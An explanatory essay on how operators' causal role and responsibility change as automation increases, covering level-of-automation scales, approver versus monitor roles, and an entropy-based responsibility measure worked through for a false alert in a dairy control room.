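# Human causal efficacy and levels of control in semi-autonomous systems: how the operator's role changes as automation increases

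## Levels of automation, operator roles and kinds of responsibility

Automation means giving a machine work that a person would otherwise do, usually only part of it. A pilot flies with an autopilot, a controller runs a plant through software, a driver lets the car hold its lane, and a programmer reviews what a coding agent proposes. Each is an operator, someone whose job is to control, approve, monitor or assist an automated system while it runs. As the system does more of the task, operators do less of it themselves and spend more of their time approving its actions, monitoring it, or helping when the system alerts them. As early as 1983, the US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

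For anybody in that position, we can ask how much difference the operator still makes to what happens, and who should answer for it when somebody gets hurt. It isn't safe to assume, as people often do, that more automation leaves the operator a smaller causal role and that a smaller causal role brings less responsibility. This is mostly because "role" and "responsibility" each cover several different things.

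A truck is moving goods around a freight depot at walking pace, and a pallet lies in its path. With no automation, the driver sees the pallet, judges the distance and presses the brake. If a sensor beeps at obstacles, the driver may notice the pallet sooner but must still press the brake. If software also does the judging, it proposes to brake, and the truck brakes once the driver presses a button. (At motorway speed, the button press would come too late.) The driver has now given up most of the perceiving and choosing, but at all three levels the truck hits the pallet if the driver does nothing.

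Supervised braking reverses that. The truck stops by itself whenever its sensors detect an obstacle, and the driver sits ready with an emergency stop. The driver affects whether the truck stops only if the sensors miss the pallet, and then stopping depends entirely on the driver. These failures come with little warning, after long stretches of uneventful watching. If there is no driver, the remaining human influence belongs to whoever set the sensitivity of the sensors, perhaps a year earlier and in another building.

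### The level scales

Engineers usually describe such a sequence with levels of automation, which rank how much of a task the machine does and how much the person does. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and manipulator arms. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the two engineers wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. The table paraphrases the scale's ten levels as restated in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table's last column is an inference from the definitions.

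| Level | What the computer does | Who acts | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Person | Everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Person | Everything |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Person | Everything, though options left off the list are easy to miss |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Person | Everything, including whether to follow the suggestion |
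| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Computer, after approval | Whether anything happens at all |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Computer | The action, until the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Computer | Only the aftermath |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Computer | Only the aftermath, if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if its program so determines | Computer | Only the aftermath, if a notice comes |
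| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Computer | Nothing, from within the system |

The ten levels cover deciding and acting, but not how the computer detected the pallet. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different extent. The beeping sensor in the depot automates much of the acquiring and some of the analysing, and leaves choosing and acting to the driver. A remote-controlled truck without its own sensors only carries out the action, after a person has acquired and analysed the information and chosen what to do.

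The division affects who can intervene. A person may keep full authority over a choice but still depend on the machine for every relevant fact. If the truck's camera is the driver's only view, the driver can overrule the software's proposal but can hardly correct the picture it is based on. This is one way in which automation, as Parasuraman and colleagues put it, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

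The standard scale of automation for road vehicles comes from SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers). *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) explains the scale in terms of what the human in the driver's seat has to do.

| SAE level | What the vehicle does | Who is driving | Who must step in |
|---|---|---|---|
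| 0 | No sustained steering or speed control | Person | Person |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, one of the two | Person, with support | Person, at any moment |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Person, who supervises constantly | Person, at any moment |
| 3 | Does all the driving in defined conditions | Vehicle, while it is engaged | Person, on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving in defined conditions, and reaches a safe state unaided | Vehicle, while it is engaged | Nobody in the vehicle |
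| 5 | Does all the driving in all ordinary conditions | Vehicle | Nobody in the vehicle |

At level 2 a person may have both hands and feet free and still be the driver, with a duty to catch whatever the software gets wrong. At level 3 the same person in the same seat is no longer driving but has to resume when the vehicle asks. One engineering grade separates the two, and for the person it is a different job. (Who counts as the driver in law is a further matter, and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act handles it by assigning legal roles.)

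### Approvers and monitors

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find a similar jump between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale. At level 5 the machine acts if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes in time. Although this is just one more increment on a scale of increasing machine authority, Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role changes from a "gate" to a "switch".

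They define a human as "in the loop" of a decision process if no run of that process can produce an effective output without the human's contribution. This person is an approver. A human is "on the loop" if the process by default produces its output without that human's contribution, but the human could step in to prevent, change or override the output or the process itself. Here the person is a monitor. "By default" means what happens when nobody outside the process intervenes.

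Imagining that the operator falls asleep is a quick way to tell an approval rule from a veto rule. If the operator is an approver, the depot truck waits for confirmation before a proposed manoeuvre, so inattention delays a needed action or prevents it altogether. If the operator is a monitor with a veto, the truck carries on, so inattention lets a bad action through. A longer veto window makes the veto more useful but does not turn it into an approval rule.

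*Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) uses the ten levels of automation to trace the shift from automated to autonomous systems. It groups levels 5 and 6 together as systems in which the machine recommends and executes actions under human oversight. Its example is a collision warning, which seems to belong at a lower level because it executes nothing. The grouping may do no harm in a rough map of machine capability, but it removes the distinction between levels 5 and 6, which would be needed after an accident.

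An approver who clicks "approve" on every item is causally necessary but may exercise no judgment, and Baum and Laux think a well-prepared monitor can protect people better than such an approver. They apply this point to European law. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and lawyers often read it as requiring a human in the loop. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. Baum and Laux read this as requiring a monitor with the preparation, information and position to step in. A person who lacks these still fits the causal description of a monitor but does not count as an overseer.

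On their account, a monitor who watches closely and rightly leaves the machine alone makes no causal difference to that particular output, which would have been the same if no one had been watching. The monitoring does change what would have happened if the output had been defective. A monitor is causally necessary only for the results of his or her interventions, while an approver is causally necessary for every result.

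The labels also depend on the decision, so one operator can have several roles in the same system. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks for confirmation before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is an approver for lane changes and a monitor for routing. For emergency braking, the driver is not a real-time monitor but may have some influence beforehand by adjusting how sensitive the braking is.

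Monitoring comes in different forms according to when the person can act:

- Synchronous monitoring happens while the system runs, and the person can stop or change an output before it takes effect. A weekly review counts as synchronous, with a delay, if the system releases nothing until the review is over.
- Asynchronous monitoring happens afterwards, through logs or audits. It can correct future behaviour but comes too late for the decision under review.
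- Anticipatory monitoring sets limits in advance, such as a trigger distance for the brakes. Baum and Laux separate it from ordinary design by requiring that the person sets the limits for a particular use of a live system and can revise them in the light of how it behaves.

Baum and Laux hold that only synchronous monitors can become necessary for an individual decision, since the others shape the process without intervening in individual cases. This seems too strong in the ordinary sense of necessity. Suppose that a supervisor shortens the trigger distance on Monday, and on Tuesday the truck brakes too late and hits someone whom the old setting would have spared. The supervisor took no part in Tuesday's decision, but the collision would not have happened without Monday's change. The restriction is better taken as a claim about who contributes within a run of the process, which means that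 the person who set the limits can still have caused the result.

### Necessity, ability to intervene and unique influence

An operator's causal efficacy is how much difference the operator's actions, actual or possible, make to the outcome. This definition still has several senses, which can lead to opposite conclusions.

An operator's action is necessary for an actual outcome if that outcome would not have occurred without it. A failure to act can also be necessary, provided that acting would have prevented the outcome. The driver who brakes by hand is necessary for the stop, and so is the approver who presses the button.

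An operator had the ability to intervene if they could have changed the outcome, whether or not they tried. This requires information, time and authority. A stop button gives the operator authority but doesn't ensure that they have the information or time to use it. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), a set of principles for designing displays and workloads, warns that people too busy with other tasks to contribute to an automated system's actions will be held responsible for actions they cannot control. Santoni de Sio and colleagues similarly observe that the speed and volume of information can leave a controller unable to steer a system while still technically "in-the-loop" and perhaps legally liable for what it does.

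Unique influence is the average share of a system's behaviour, over many cases, that comes from the operator rather than the machine. Researchers have measured it with entropy, a quantity from information theory. An approver who accepted the last five hundred proposals was necessary for all five hundred actions, but had almost no unique influence, because anyone who knew the proposals could have predicted the approvals. A monitor who stops a truck once a year also has very little unique influence, though that one intervention may have saved a life.

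How the operator reaches a judgment also matters. Baum and Laux contrast a judge who weighs a computed risk score against independent legal reasoning with a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay. Their test is whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgment by independent means. Both the judge and the surgeon are necessary for the outcome, but if the machine's output is wrong, the judge can check it against their own legal reasoning, while the surgeon may have no other way to check it.

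A step up the scale need not reduce every aspect of the operator's control. When a system moves from level 5 to level 6, the operator is no longer necessary in routine cases but may be better able to intervene. An operator who used to face a hundred approval requests an hour, for example, may now have an afternoon to consider the two that look odd. However, a level 6 system with a half-second veto window could leave the operator unable to intervene at all.

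### Role, causal, moral and legal responsibility

"Responsible" is at least as ambiguous as "involved". In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish four meanings, following a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Role responsibility is the set of tasks and duties that go with a position. The depot monitor has a duty to watch the trucks and stop them when necessary, and has it before anything goes wrong. Porter and colleagues add that, to be reasonable, such an assignment should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. They cite instant takeover of an automated vehicle as a duty that is not achievable.

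Causal responsibility is a person's actual contribution to an outcome. For Porter and colleagues, being a cause is enough, even if it is not the main one. They suggest the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The test therefore includes causes that were not themselves necessary for the result. For example, if a driver brakes just as the automatic braking engages, and either alone would have stopped the truck, neither was necessary. Both are still causes under NESS, because each belongs to a set of conditions that was sufficient to stop the truck and would not have been sufficient without it.

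To be morally responsible is to be a fitting target of praise or blame. For Porter and colleagues, an outcome is attributable to someone who was a cause of it, could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a duty or of an ordinary standard of care.

Liability is the legal obligation to pay for an outcome or face punishment for it. In common-law countries, a crime generally requires both prohibited conduct and a state of mind such as intention or recklessness. Negligence, the usual basis for a civil claim, requires a duty of care and a breach of that duty that caused the kind of harm the duty was meant to prevent.

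An invented accident shows how these kinds of responsibility can fall on different people. A supervised depot truck hits a worker. The monitor saw the collision coming and pressed the stop button in time, but the radio link to the truck was down. She had role responsibility for preventing the collision and carried it out, but she had no way to affect the result. The evening before, a cleaner had wiped the truck's sensor with the fluid that the manual prescribes, which left a film. He was a cause of the collision but could not have foreseen it, so blame would be misplaced. The shift manager knew that the link kept failing and ran the trucks anyway. He is causally and morally responsible, and probably negligent. The company has to pay for his negligence even if none of its directors knew of the fault.

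The company's position needs a qualification. Porter and colleagues list causal responsibility as a necessary condition of both liability and moral responsibility. But *What's my role?* (2024), which applies the same fourfold division to safety-critical systems, points out that someone can be vicariously responsible without having causally contributed. The standard case is an employer who pays for an employee's wrong. The two claims can be reconciled, because someone must have caused the harm, though not necessarily the party that pays. Still, a diagram of causes is not enough to determine who is liable.

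The size of an operator's causal share also does not seem to show how far the operator is at fault. In Porter and colleagues' list, necessity bears on whether a person was a cause, and ability to intervene bears on whether the person could have acted otherwise and foreseen the result. Unique influence corresponds to nothing on the list. Porter and colleagues allow that fault is often a matter of degree, but they would have an investigator ask whether the nearest operator could practically have acted differently and understood the situation well enough. A person monitoring the system who can affect the outcome in only one case in a thousand, but has ten clear seconds to act in that case, can fully meet those conditions.

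The opposite and more familiar mistake is to hold the operator responsible for a wider failure. Porter and colleagues describe the operator as a potential "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash, and as a "liability sink", who absorbs the legal claims. The operator was the last person able to act and is often the easiest to sue. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation from a diagnostic system may carry the whole liability even though the system was at fault. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system cannot be liable, because no legal system treats it as a legal person, and cannot be morally to blame, because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. If no person seems to qualify either, there is a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly answer. Santoni de Sio and colleagues propose to close such gaps through meaningful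 human control, which requires that a system respond to human reasons and that its conduct be traceable to a person who understands it.

### Critics and defenders of the scales

Some people complain that level scales do not identify who is responsible for outcomes. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports this complaint from the engineer David Kaber's survey of criticisms. Kaber, whose article opened a special journal issue on the subject, wants to refine the scales and keep them. The complaint is correct, because a level specifies only who does what. Responsibility also depends on how long the person had, what the screen showed and which duties the employer had assigned. But Sheridan and Verplank never offered their scale as a way to assign responsibility, so the objection applies to people who infer blame from a level, not to the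 scale itself.

A more damaging criticism is that levels fail to predict how well operators will perform, which human-factors researchers did want from them. The usual prediction is called the lumberjack effect (the higher the tree, the harder it falls). In the version from NASA lecture slides, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when the automation works and greater problems when it fails. The main support for this prediction is Linda Onnasch and colleagues' meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

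In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning found that only four of those 18 experiments had used participants other than students. They compared these four with their own experiment, which used licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale plant simulator. The rank correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance of the main task was strongly negative in one of the five studies (−0.816), perfectly positive in another, and zero in the other three. In the nuclear study, automating more of the operators' procedures did not change performance or workload, and was associated with better situation awareness, or understanding of what the plant was doing. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels may predict behaviour in simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours. They see little evidence that levels do so in complex plants,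 and suspect that the concept itself is flawed and that finer-grained levels will not fix it.

Five studies is a small sample, and a zero correlation in a small experiment may only mean that the experiment could not detect an effect. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, later tested the lumberjack prediction with expert operators on realistic tasks in a nuclear simulator and reported no such trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, answered that the study had not properly tested the prediction. The most careful conclusion is probably that nobody has shown that the level of automation reliably predicts how experts perform in complex plants, though it may still affect them.

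Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report on flight-deck automation for the US aviation regulator, which found that several airlines had started with rigid, numbered levels and later abandoned them. Pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions to suit the situation, and these combinations do not fall into a single order from low to high automation. The car that seeks approval for lane changes but brakes on its own has the same problem with just two functions. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker presented two of the best-known scales and asked whether anyone in the room found the idea useful, and nobody did.

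Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber defends levels as handy and says designers have nothing better. They reply that a model which predicts poorly is not handy, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it. Their reply seems fair as an argument about prediction, but the scales are also used for description, where they have held up better. In the slides *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019), Kaber treats levels as a basis for conceptual design and calls for fuller descriptions of how people respond to each. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), on systems that join people, software and physical machinery, defines each level by the set of actions open to the automation. It then uses formal methods to check whether a design at that level can meet its goals safely, given how the human behaves. This procedure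 does not require the level by itself to predict an operator's performance.

Even as descriptions, the scales have surprising gaps. Jamieson and Skraaning note that the SAE taxonomy leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance because these act briefly and do not drive the car. A car that stops for an obstacle faster than its driver could react can therefore rank at level 0.

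## A dairy control room where the operator's measured share was zero

Level scales don't measure how much the operator contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to calculate the operator's unique influence. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied it to a recurring fault at a cheese factory in Israel, in which an operator who trusts a false alert pumps detergent into a container full of milk. They calculated the operator's share as zero. Yet four of the five employees they consulted held the operator fully responsible for the most expensive version of the mistake.

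### Unique influence as unpredictability

The measure depends on how well someone could predict the operator's choices from the machine's output alone. The operator contributes nothing separate from the machine if the output always predicts the choice, while the choices come entirely from the operator if the output doesn't help predict them.

Entropy puts this on a scale. It measures how unpredictable something is, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin with two heads has 0, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. (The formula multiplies each outcome's probability by its logarithm to base 2, adds up the results and reverses the sign.) If Y is the machine's classification of a case, X is the operator's choice and H is entropy, then:

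unique influence = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H(X) measures how unpredictable the operator's choices are, and H(X|Y) measures how unpredictable they remain once we know the machine's output. We find H(X|Y) by subtracting the entropy of the machine's output from the joint entropy of the choices and the output: H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y). The dairy paper misprints this as H(X,Y) − H(X), which is the uncertainty that remains about the machine's output once we know the operator's choices. The misprint doesn't change the paper's result, because both quantities are zero there.

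Suppose a machine outputs "accept" in half of all cases and "reject" in the other half, and the operator agrees with it 90% of the time, whichever it outputs. The four combinations of output and choice have probabilities of 45%, 5%, 5% and 45%, and a joint entropy of 1.47 bits. Subtracting the 1 bit of entropy in the machine's output leaves 0.47 bits. The operator also accepts half of the cases, so H(X) is 1 bit and the score is 47%. The table gives the same calculation for other operators.

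| Operator's behaviour | Uncertainty left once the output is known (bits) | Unique influence |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees with the machine | 0 | 0% |
| Agrees 99% of the time | 0.08 | 8% |
| Agrees 90% of the time | 0.47 | 47% |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 100% |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 0% |

An operator who disagrees with the machine in one case out of ten has a measured share of nearly half the maximum, because it is hard to predict which case it will be. The last two rows are stranger. An operator who decides by tossing a coin has the maximum share, since the machine's output does not help predict the toss. An operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends has a share of zero, even though that operator turns every correct output into a wrong decision.

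So the measure counts noise as influence unless something rules the noise out. In their applications, Douer and Meyer rule it out by assuming a rational operator who knows how good the machine is and picks the option with the best expected result. Such an operator departs from the machine's output only because of information or preferences the machine lacks, so unpredictability is a fair sign of a contribution. With real people, distraction and error also raise the score. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) describes a similar weakness in an information-based score for human contributions to AI-assisted writing, which gives too much credit for rare strings of text that anyone could have copied.

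The calculation also needs a long record during which neither the operator nor the machine changes. This condition fails if the operator is still learning the system or tires towards the end of a shift, but it is often possible to pick out a stable period.

### Results for a target-classification system

Douer and Meyer analyzed the example of a weapon system that detects objects, classifies each one as a target or not, and fires at targets with some human involvement. The operator sees the machine's classification and also observes the object independently, perhaps by its visual appearance where the machine uses its electromagnetic signature. Both can be wrong, because targets and other objects look partly alike. An observer's sensitivity is how well it can tell them apart, measured as the average distance between the two kinds of object as that observer perceives them, in standard deviations.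 A rational operator needs less evidence of their own to fire if the machine has classified the object as a target, and more if it hasn't.

In this model, the operator's share rises with the operator's sensitivity and falls with the machine's. The share drops below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. It is nearly 100% when the machine has less than a third of the operator's sensitivity. When the two are equally sensitive, the operator's share is 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor machine adds little even to a poor operator's performance.

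These figures assume that the operator and the machine's designers weigh errors in the same way. Suppose instead that the operator thinks it far worse to fire at a civilian than to miss a target, while the designers set the machine to miss as few targets as possible. The operator then has reason to discount the machine's advice, even if the machine is much better at telling targets from civilians. For a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, Douer and Meyer found that the operator's share was under 10% when the two had similar thresholds for calling something a target, and 40–50% when their thresholds differed by more than a factor of ten. An operator with different priorities can therefore have considerable influence without detecting anything the machine missed.

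The model also gives an approver and a monitor the same score. Both weigh the same information and decide whether to fire, and they differ only in which choice requires an action. Douer and Meyer conclude that this distinction matters less than people usually think, and that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

This seems to conflict with Baum and Laux, who hold that approvers and monitors differ in their causal influence on outcomes. But Douer and Meyer's model leaves out time and assumes that the operator attends to every case. Suppose that the machine proposes to fire in half of all cases, and that the operator always agrees with it but sleeps through one case in five. If she is a monitor, she scores 0%, since the machine's decision takes effect even when she is asleep. If she is an approver, she scores about 37%, because some proposals lapse and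 the machine's output doesn't show which ones. The equal scores therefore depend on an alert operator. In this example, the approver scores higher only because she sleeps through some cases, which is not a kind of human involvement people want.

A less obvious problem arises when the operator and the machine agree because both are right. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) gives the example of a machine that recognises 69% of targets and mistakes 7% of other objects for targets, when one object in five is a target. An infallible observer who worked beside this machine and never looked at its output would make the same choices if it were switched off. But the formula gives her a share of only about 67%, because she and the machine both tend to follow the truth, so its output still helps predict her choices.

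This limits one of the 2018 paper's two propositions, that the operator's share approaches 100% as the ratio of the machine's sensitivity to the operator's approaches zero. The proof treats an operator who ignores the machine as statistically independent of it. That is correct if the ratio falls because the machine gets worse. If the ratio falls because the operator gets better while the machine stays the same, the two will still agree often, and the share levels off below 100%.

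Douer and Meyer also assume that the operator and the machine use separate information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) instead has both draw on a common pool of cues and lets the overlap vary between tasks. A person who watches the same camera feed as the software can add much less than one who sees the scene through a window. The assumption of separate information seems reasonable in the dairy, because the machine relies on a sensor in the container and the operator relies on his memory of when he last filled it.

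### The false "empty" alert

The dairy runs day and night except on Saturdays. An operator and a shift supervisor control it from a single room in twelve-hour shifts, and go out to connect delivery trucks to the milk containers by hand. Each of the 30 containers holds enough milk for about four hours of production, and then needs an hour's cleaning before anyone can refill it. When a sensor in a container detects no milk, the control room gets an alert and the operator presses a button that starts an automatic flush with detergent.

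About once a month, one of the 30 sensors short-circuits and indicates that a container is empty when it still has milk in it. The sensor's design rules out the opposite error. If the operator presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk, and after about five minutes the production line starts to turn out green product. To check first, the operator has to leave the control room for a quarter of an hour, climb a ladder to the top of the container and look inside.

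Douer and colleagues put the average cost of a wrong flush at 5,040 shekels in milk and detergent, and the cost of a needless check at 750 shekels in delayed production. Each container gives 4.8 correct alerts a day, so in a working month of 27 days the plant has 3,888 correct alerts and one false one. About 99.975% of alerts are therefore correct. The operators estimated that they were 90% accurate when judging from memory whether a container was empty.

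If the operator also thinks the container is empty, he has no reason to check. But he may remember filling it recently. If his memory is wrong one time in ten, he will disagree with about 389 of the month's correct alerts, and probably with the false one too. When he disagrees, the chance that the container is empty is still 99.775%. The expected cost is then about 748 shekels for checking and about 11 for flushing, so the best policy is to comply with every alert, including those he doubts.

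If the operator complies with every alert, the plant loses one container of milk a month. Checking every alert would cost 2.9 million shekels and take 972 hours, but the working month has only 648. If the operator checked only when memory disagreed with the alert, needless trips would still cost the plant about 292,000 shekels a month, and the checks would avoid a loss of 5,040 shekels nine times out of ten.

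With the same costs, the operator's memory would have to be about 99.83% accurate to change this, or wrong no more than once in roughly 600 cases. A check is worth its cost only if the chance that the alert is false exceeds about 13%, and a memory that is right 90% of the time raises that chance from 0.025% to 0.22%. The conclusion also depends little on the cost estimates. Douer and colleagues mention indirect costs that they did not price, such as damage to the operator's reputation, but a wrong flush would have to cost about 333,000 shekels before a doubtful operator should climb the ladder to check.

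A rational operator therefore flushes whenever there is an alert and never otherwise. The alert fully determines the operator's action, so H(X|Y) and the operator's unique influence are both zero. *Operator responsibility for outcomes* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2020), the peer-reviewed version of the study, repeats this result.

The score of zero is for an ideal operator. The researchers did not record how often the dairy's actual operators complied. If some of them walk out to the containers when in doubt, their real score is above zero, but by the plant's own figures, this extra influence makes their work worse.

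### How the staff assigned responsibility

Douer and colleagues described three incidents to five people at the dairy and asked them to rate the operator's action and the operator's responsibility for the loss.

In the first case, the alert comes during a busy morning. The shift supervisor, who filled the container half an hour earlier, is away on another necessary task. The operator flushes immediately and ruins 2,000 litres of milk, worth 10,000 shekels. In the second, a tired operator near the end of an afternoon shift remembers that somebody filled the container some hours ago, finds the alert plausible and flushes, losing 400 litres worth 2,000 shekels. In the third, the operator is alone in the control room and believes he filled the container only two hours ago, so he goes to look. The alert was correct, and the delay costs 750 shekels.

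| Respondent | Flushed a full container | Flushed a partly filled container | Checked an empty container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | Low responsibility | Low | Low |
| Shift supervisor | Full | Partial | Responsible for the delay |
| Chief financial officer | Full | Partial | Responsible for the delay |
| Quality assurance manager | Full | Partial | Low |
| Production-line worker | Full | Full | Responsible for the delay |

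The operator defended the person in the control room every time. For the first incident, he said the alerts are very reliable and many arrive every day, so it is customary and logical to act on them. The supervisor replied that the person in the control room could have called him back to consult, and the two managers also faulted that person for not doing so. The production-line worker held control-room operators fully responsible for such mistakes in general, because they stop the line and make extra work for everyone on it.

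The most surprising result is that most respondents thought the operator had acted correctly in the third incident, the only one of the three in which he chose badly by the plant's costs. The quality assurance manager said she always prefers to check if there is any doubt, even at a minor cost. That is sensible for a single doubtful container, but it would be far too expensive as a rule for 389 doubtful alerts a month, which people don't see when they judge one incident.

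Douer and colleagues compare the results to the "fundamental attribution error", people's tendency to explain what others do by their character and to overlook their circumstances. The dairy provides only weak evidence of this tendency. Only one respondent was an operator, and he may have been lenient because he knew how reliable the alerts were, not because he was judging someone in his own position. The second incident involved a smaller loss and a more plausible alert than the first, so we can't tell which change softened the managers' ratings. The researchers themselves describe the answers as anecdotal. Douer and Meyer had already tested the measure against people's judgments in the laboratory in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019).

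### From an average to a single incident

Douer and colleagues say that the operator in the first incident "objectively" had no causal responsibility, which suggests that the managers were wrong. But unique influence is an average over many cases, and the managers were judging one. Douer and Meyer (2023) accept that the entropy measure cannot apply to a single past event, because we observe each variable only once and so have no distribution from which to calculate entropy. They offer two other measures for such events.

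One measure is the operator's share of the information behind the decision. It compares the probabilities a rational operator would assign using all the available information with those based on the machine's output alone and those based on the operator's own observations alone. The closer the full assessment is to the one based on the machine's output alone, the smaller the operator's share. The other measure is how reasonable the action was, given everything the operator knew at the time. It compares the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best one.

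In their worked example, a machine classifies an object as a signal, and its output alone gives a 72% probability that the object is one. The operator's own observation alone gives 1%. Together they give 8%, so most of the information came from the operator, whose share is 79%. The operator rejects the object, which turns out to be a signal. The decision was still reasonable, since rejecting the object would be wrong in only 8% of such cases.

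If the operator in the first dairy incident had no memory of that container, all his information came from the alert. His share of it was then zero, and pressing the button was fully reasonable. Both measures therefore support the original verdict, this time for a single event.

The third incident reveals a defect in the reasonableness measure, though. The formula raises *e* to the power of each action's expected value, then divides the result for the chosen action by the result for the best one. Checking was about 737 shekels worse than flushing, so the operator who went to look scores practically zero. If we count in thousands of shekels, the difference is 0.737 and the same decision scores 48%. A measure of how reasonable a decision was should not depend on the unit of currency, and it is hard to see how a court or an employer could use this one until somebody fixes the scale.

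### A button press that was necessary for the loss

However small the operator's unique influence was, the milk would not have been lost if he had not pressed the button, so by that test his action decided the outcome.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern offer a measure that reflects this. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Their example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have reversed the result by voting the other way, so N is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before a single vote could matter, so each voter's degree is 1/6. This measure is often called pivotality because it shows how close a person came to being decisive.

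In the dairy, the loss depended on the button press without anything else having to change, so the operator's degree of responsibility is 1. The sensor's short circuit also has a degree of 1, because without it there would have been no alert. The degrees need not add up to 1, and a high degree for one cause does not reduce the degree for another.

In their 2018 paper, Douer and Meyer argue that pivotality has limited value for automated systems. It applies to a known set of actions with a known outcome, while a designer needs to know what an operator will contribute on average to future events. This is a good reason for designers to prefer an average, but it doesn't apply to accident investigators, who know the actions and the outcome.

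The fraction 1/(N+1) is open to dispute. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that in some settings the degree of responsibility should halve with each change that has to happen first. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that the fraction reflects only the smallest group a person belongs to. In its example, players 1 and 3 are jointly responsible for an outcome, and so are players 2 and 3. All three get a degree of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. The paper prefers the Shapley value, which divides a total according to what each player adds to every possible group.

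Halving would not affect the dairy operator, for whom N is 0, but the Shapley value would. If we treat the faulty sensor as the other player, the two are in the same position and get half each. So the operator's part in the loss is nothing, a half or everything, depending on the measure. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses how mathematicians should disclose their use of AI, warns that a percentage split between human and machine "lacks a stable interpretation" unless we specify what it measures, and the same is true of a split between the operator and the sensor.

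Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately from responsibility, because a person can be pivotal without being blameworthy. A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they should have expected, given what they knew before acting. In their example, one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, and nobody knows which one. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. When the dairy operator pressed the button, the chance that he was about to ruin a container of milk was about 1 in 4,000, so his degree of blame is about 1/4,000. This fits his colleague's defence of him much better than it fits the managers' verdict, and it is compatible with his having caused the loss.

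### Whether the operator should have asked

The low figure depends on what the operator knew, and the supervisor's complaint was that he could have found out more. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same argument in the case of a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects. If the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure, the degree of blame is 0. But a lawyer might argue that the doctor should have known this, because the danger is well documented, and should have measured the patient's blood pressure. By that standard, the degree of blame is high.

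The supervisor knew that a full container lasts about four hours and that he had filled this one half an hour earlier. To anyone who knew this, the alert was almost certainly false. This evidence was far stronger than a general memory that errs one time in ten, and it would probably have justified climbing the ladder. The calculation that made compliance optimal leaves it out, because it gives the operator only two options, to flush or to go and look. Both of Douer and Meyer's measures for single events support the operator, but that doesn't help, because they take the information he had as given.

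Still, it matters whether he had any reason to call. Even if the answer were always right, asking about every one of the 72 or so alerts in a twelve-hour shift would save the plant an average of 1.26 shekels per alert. At the dairy's own rate of 750 shekels for a fifteen-minute delay, asking would be worthwhile only if it took less than about a second and a half. If the operator already suspects that the container is full, asking is worth about 11 shekels, or 14 seconds of delay. A quick question across the room would then be worthwhile, but a phone call might not be unless his suspicion was stronger than usual.

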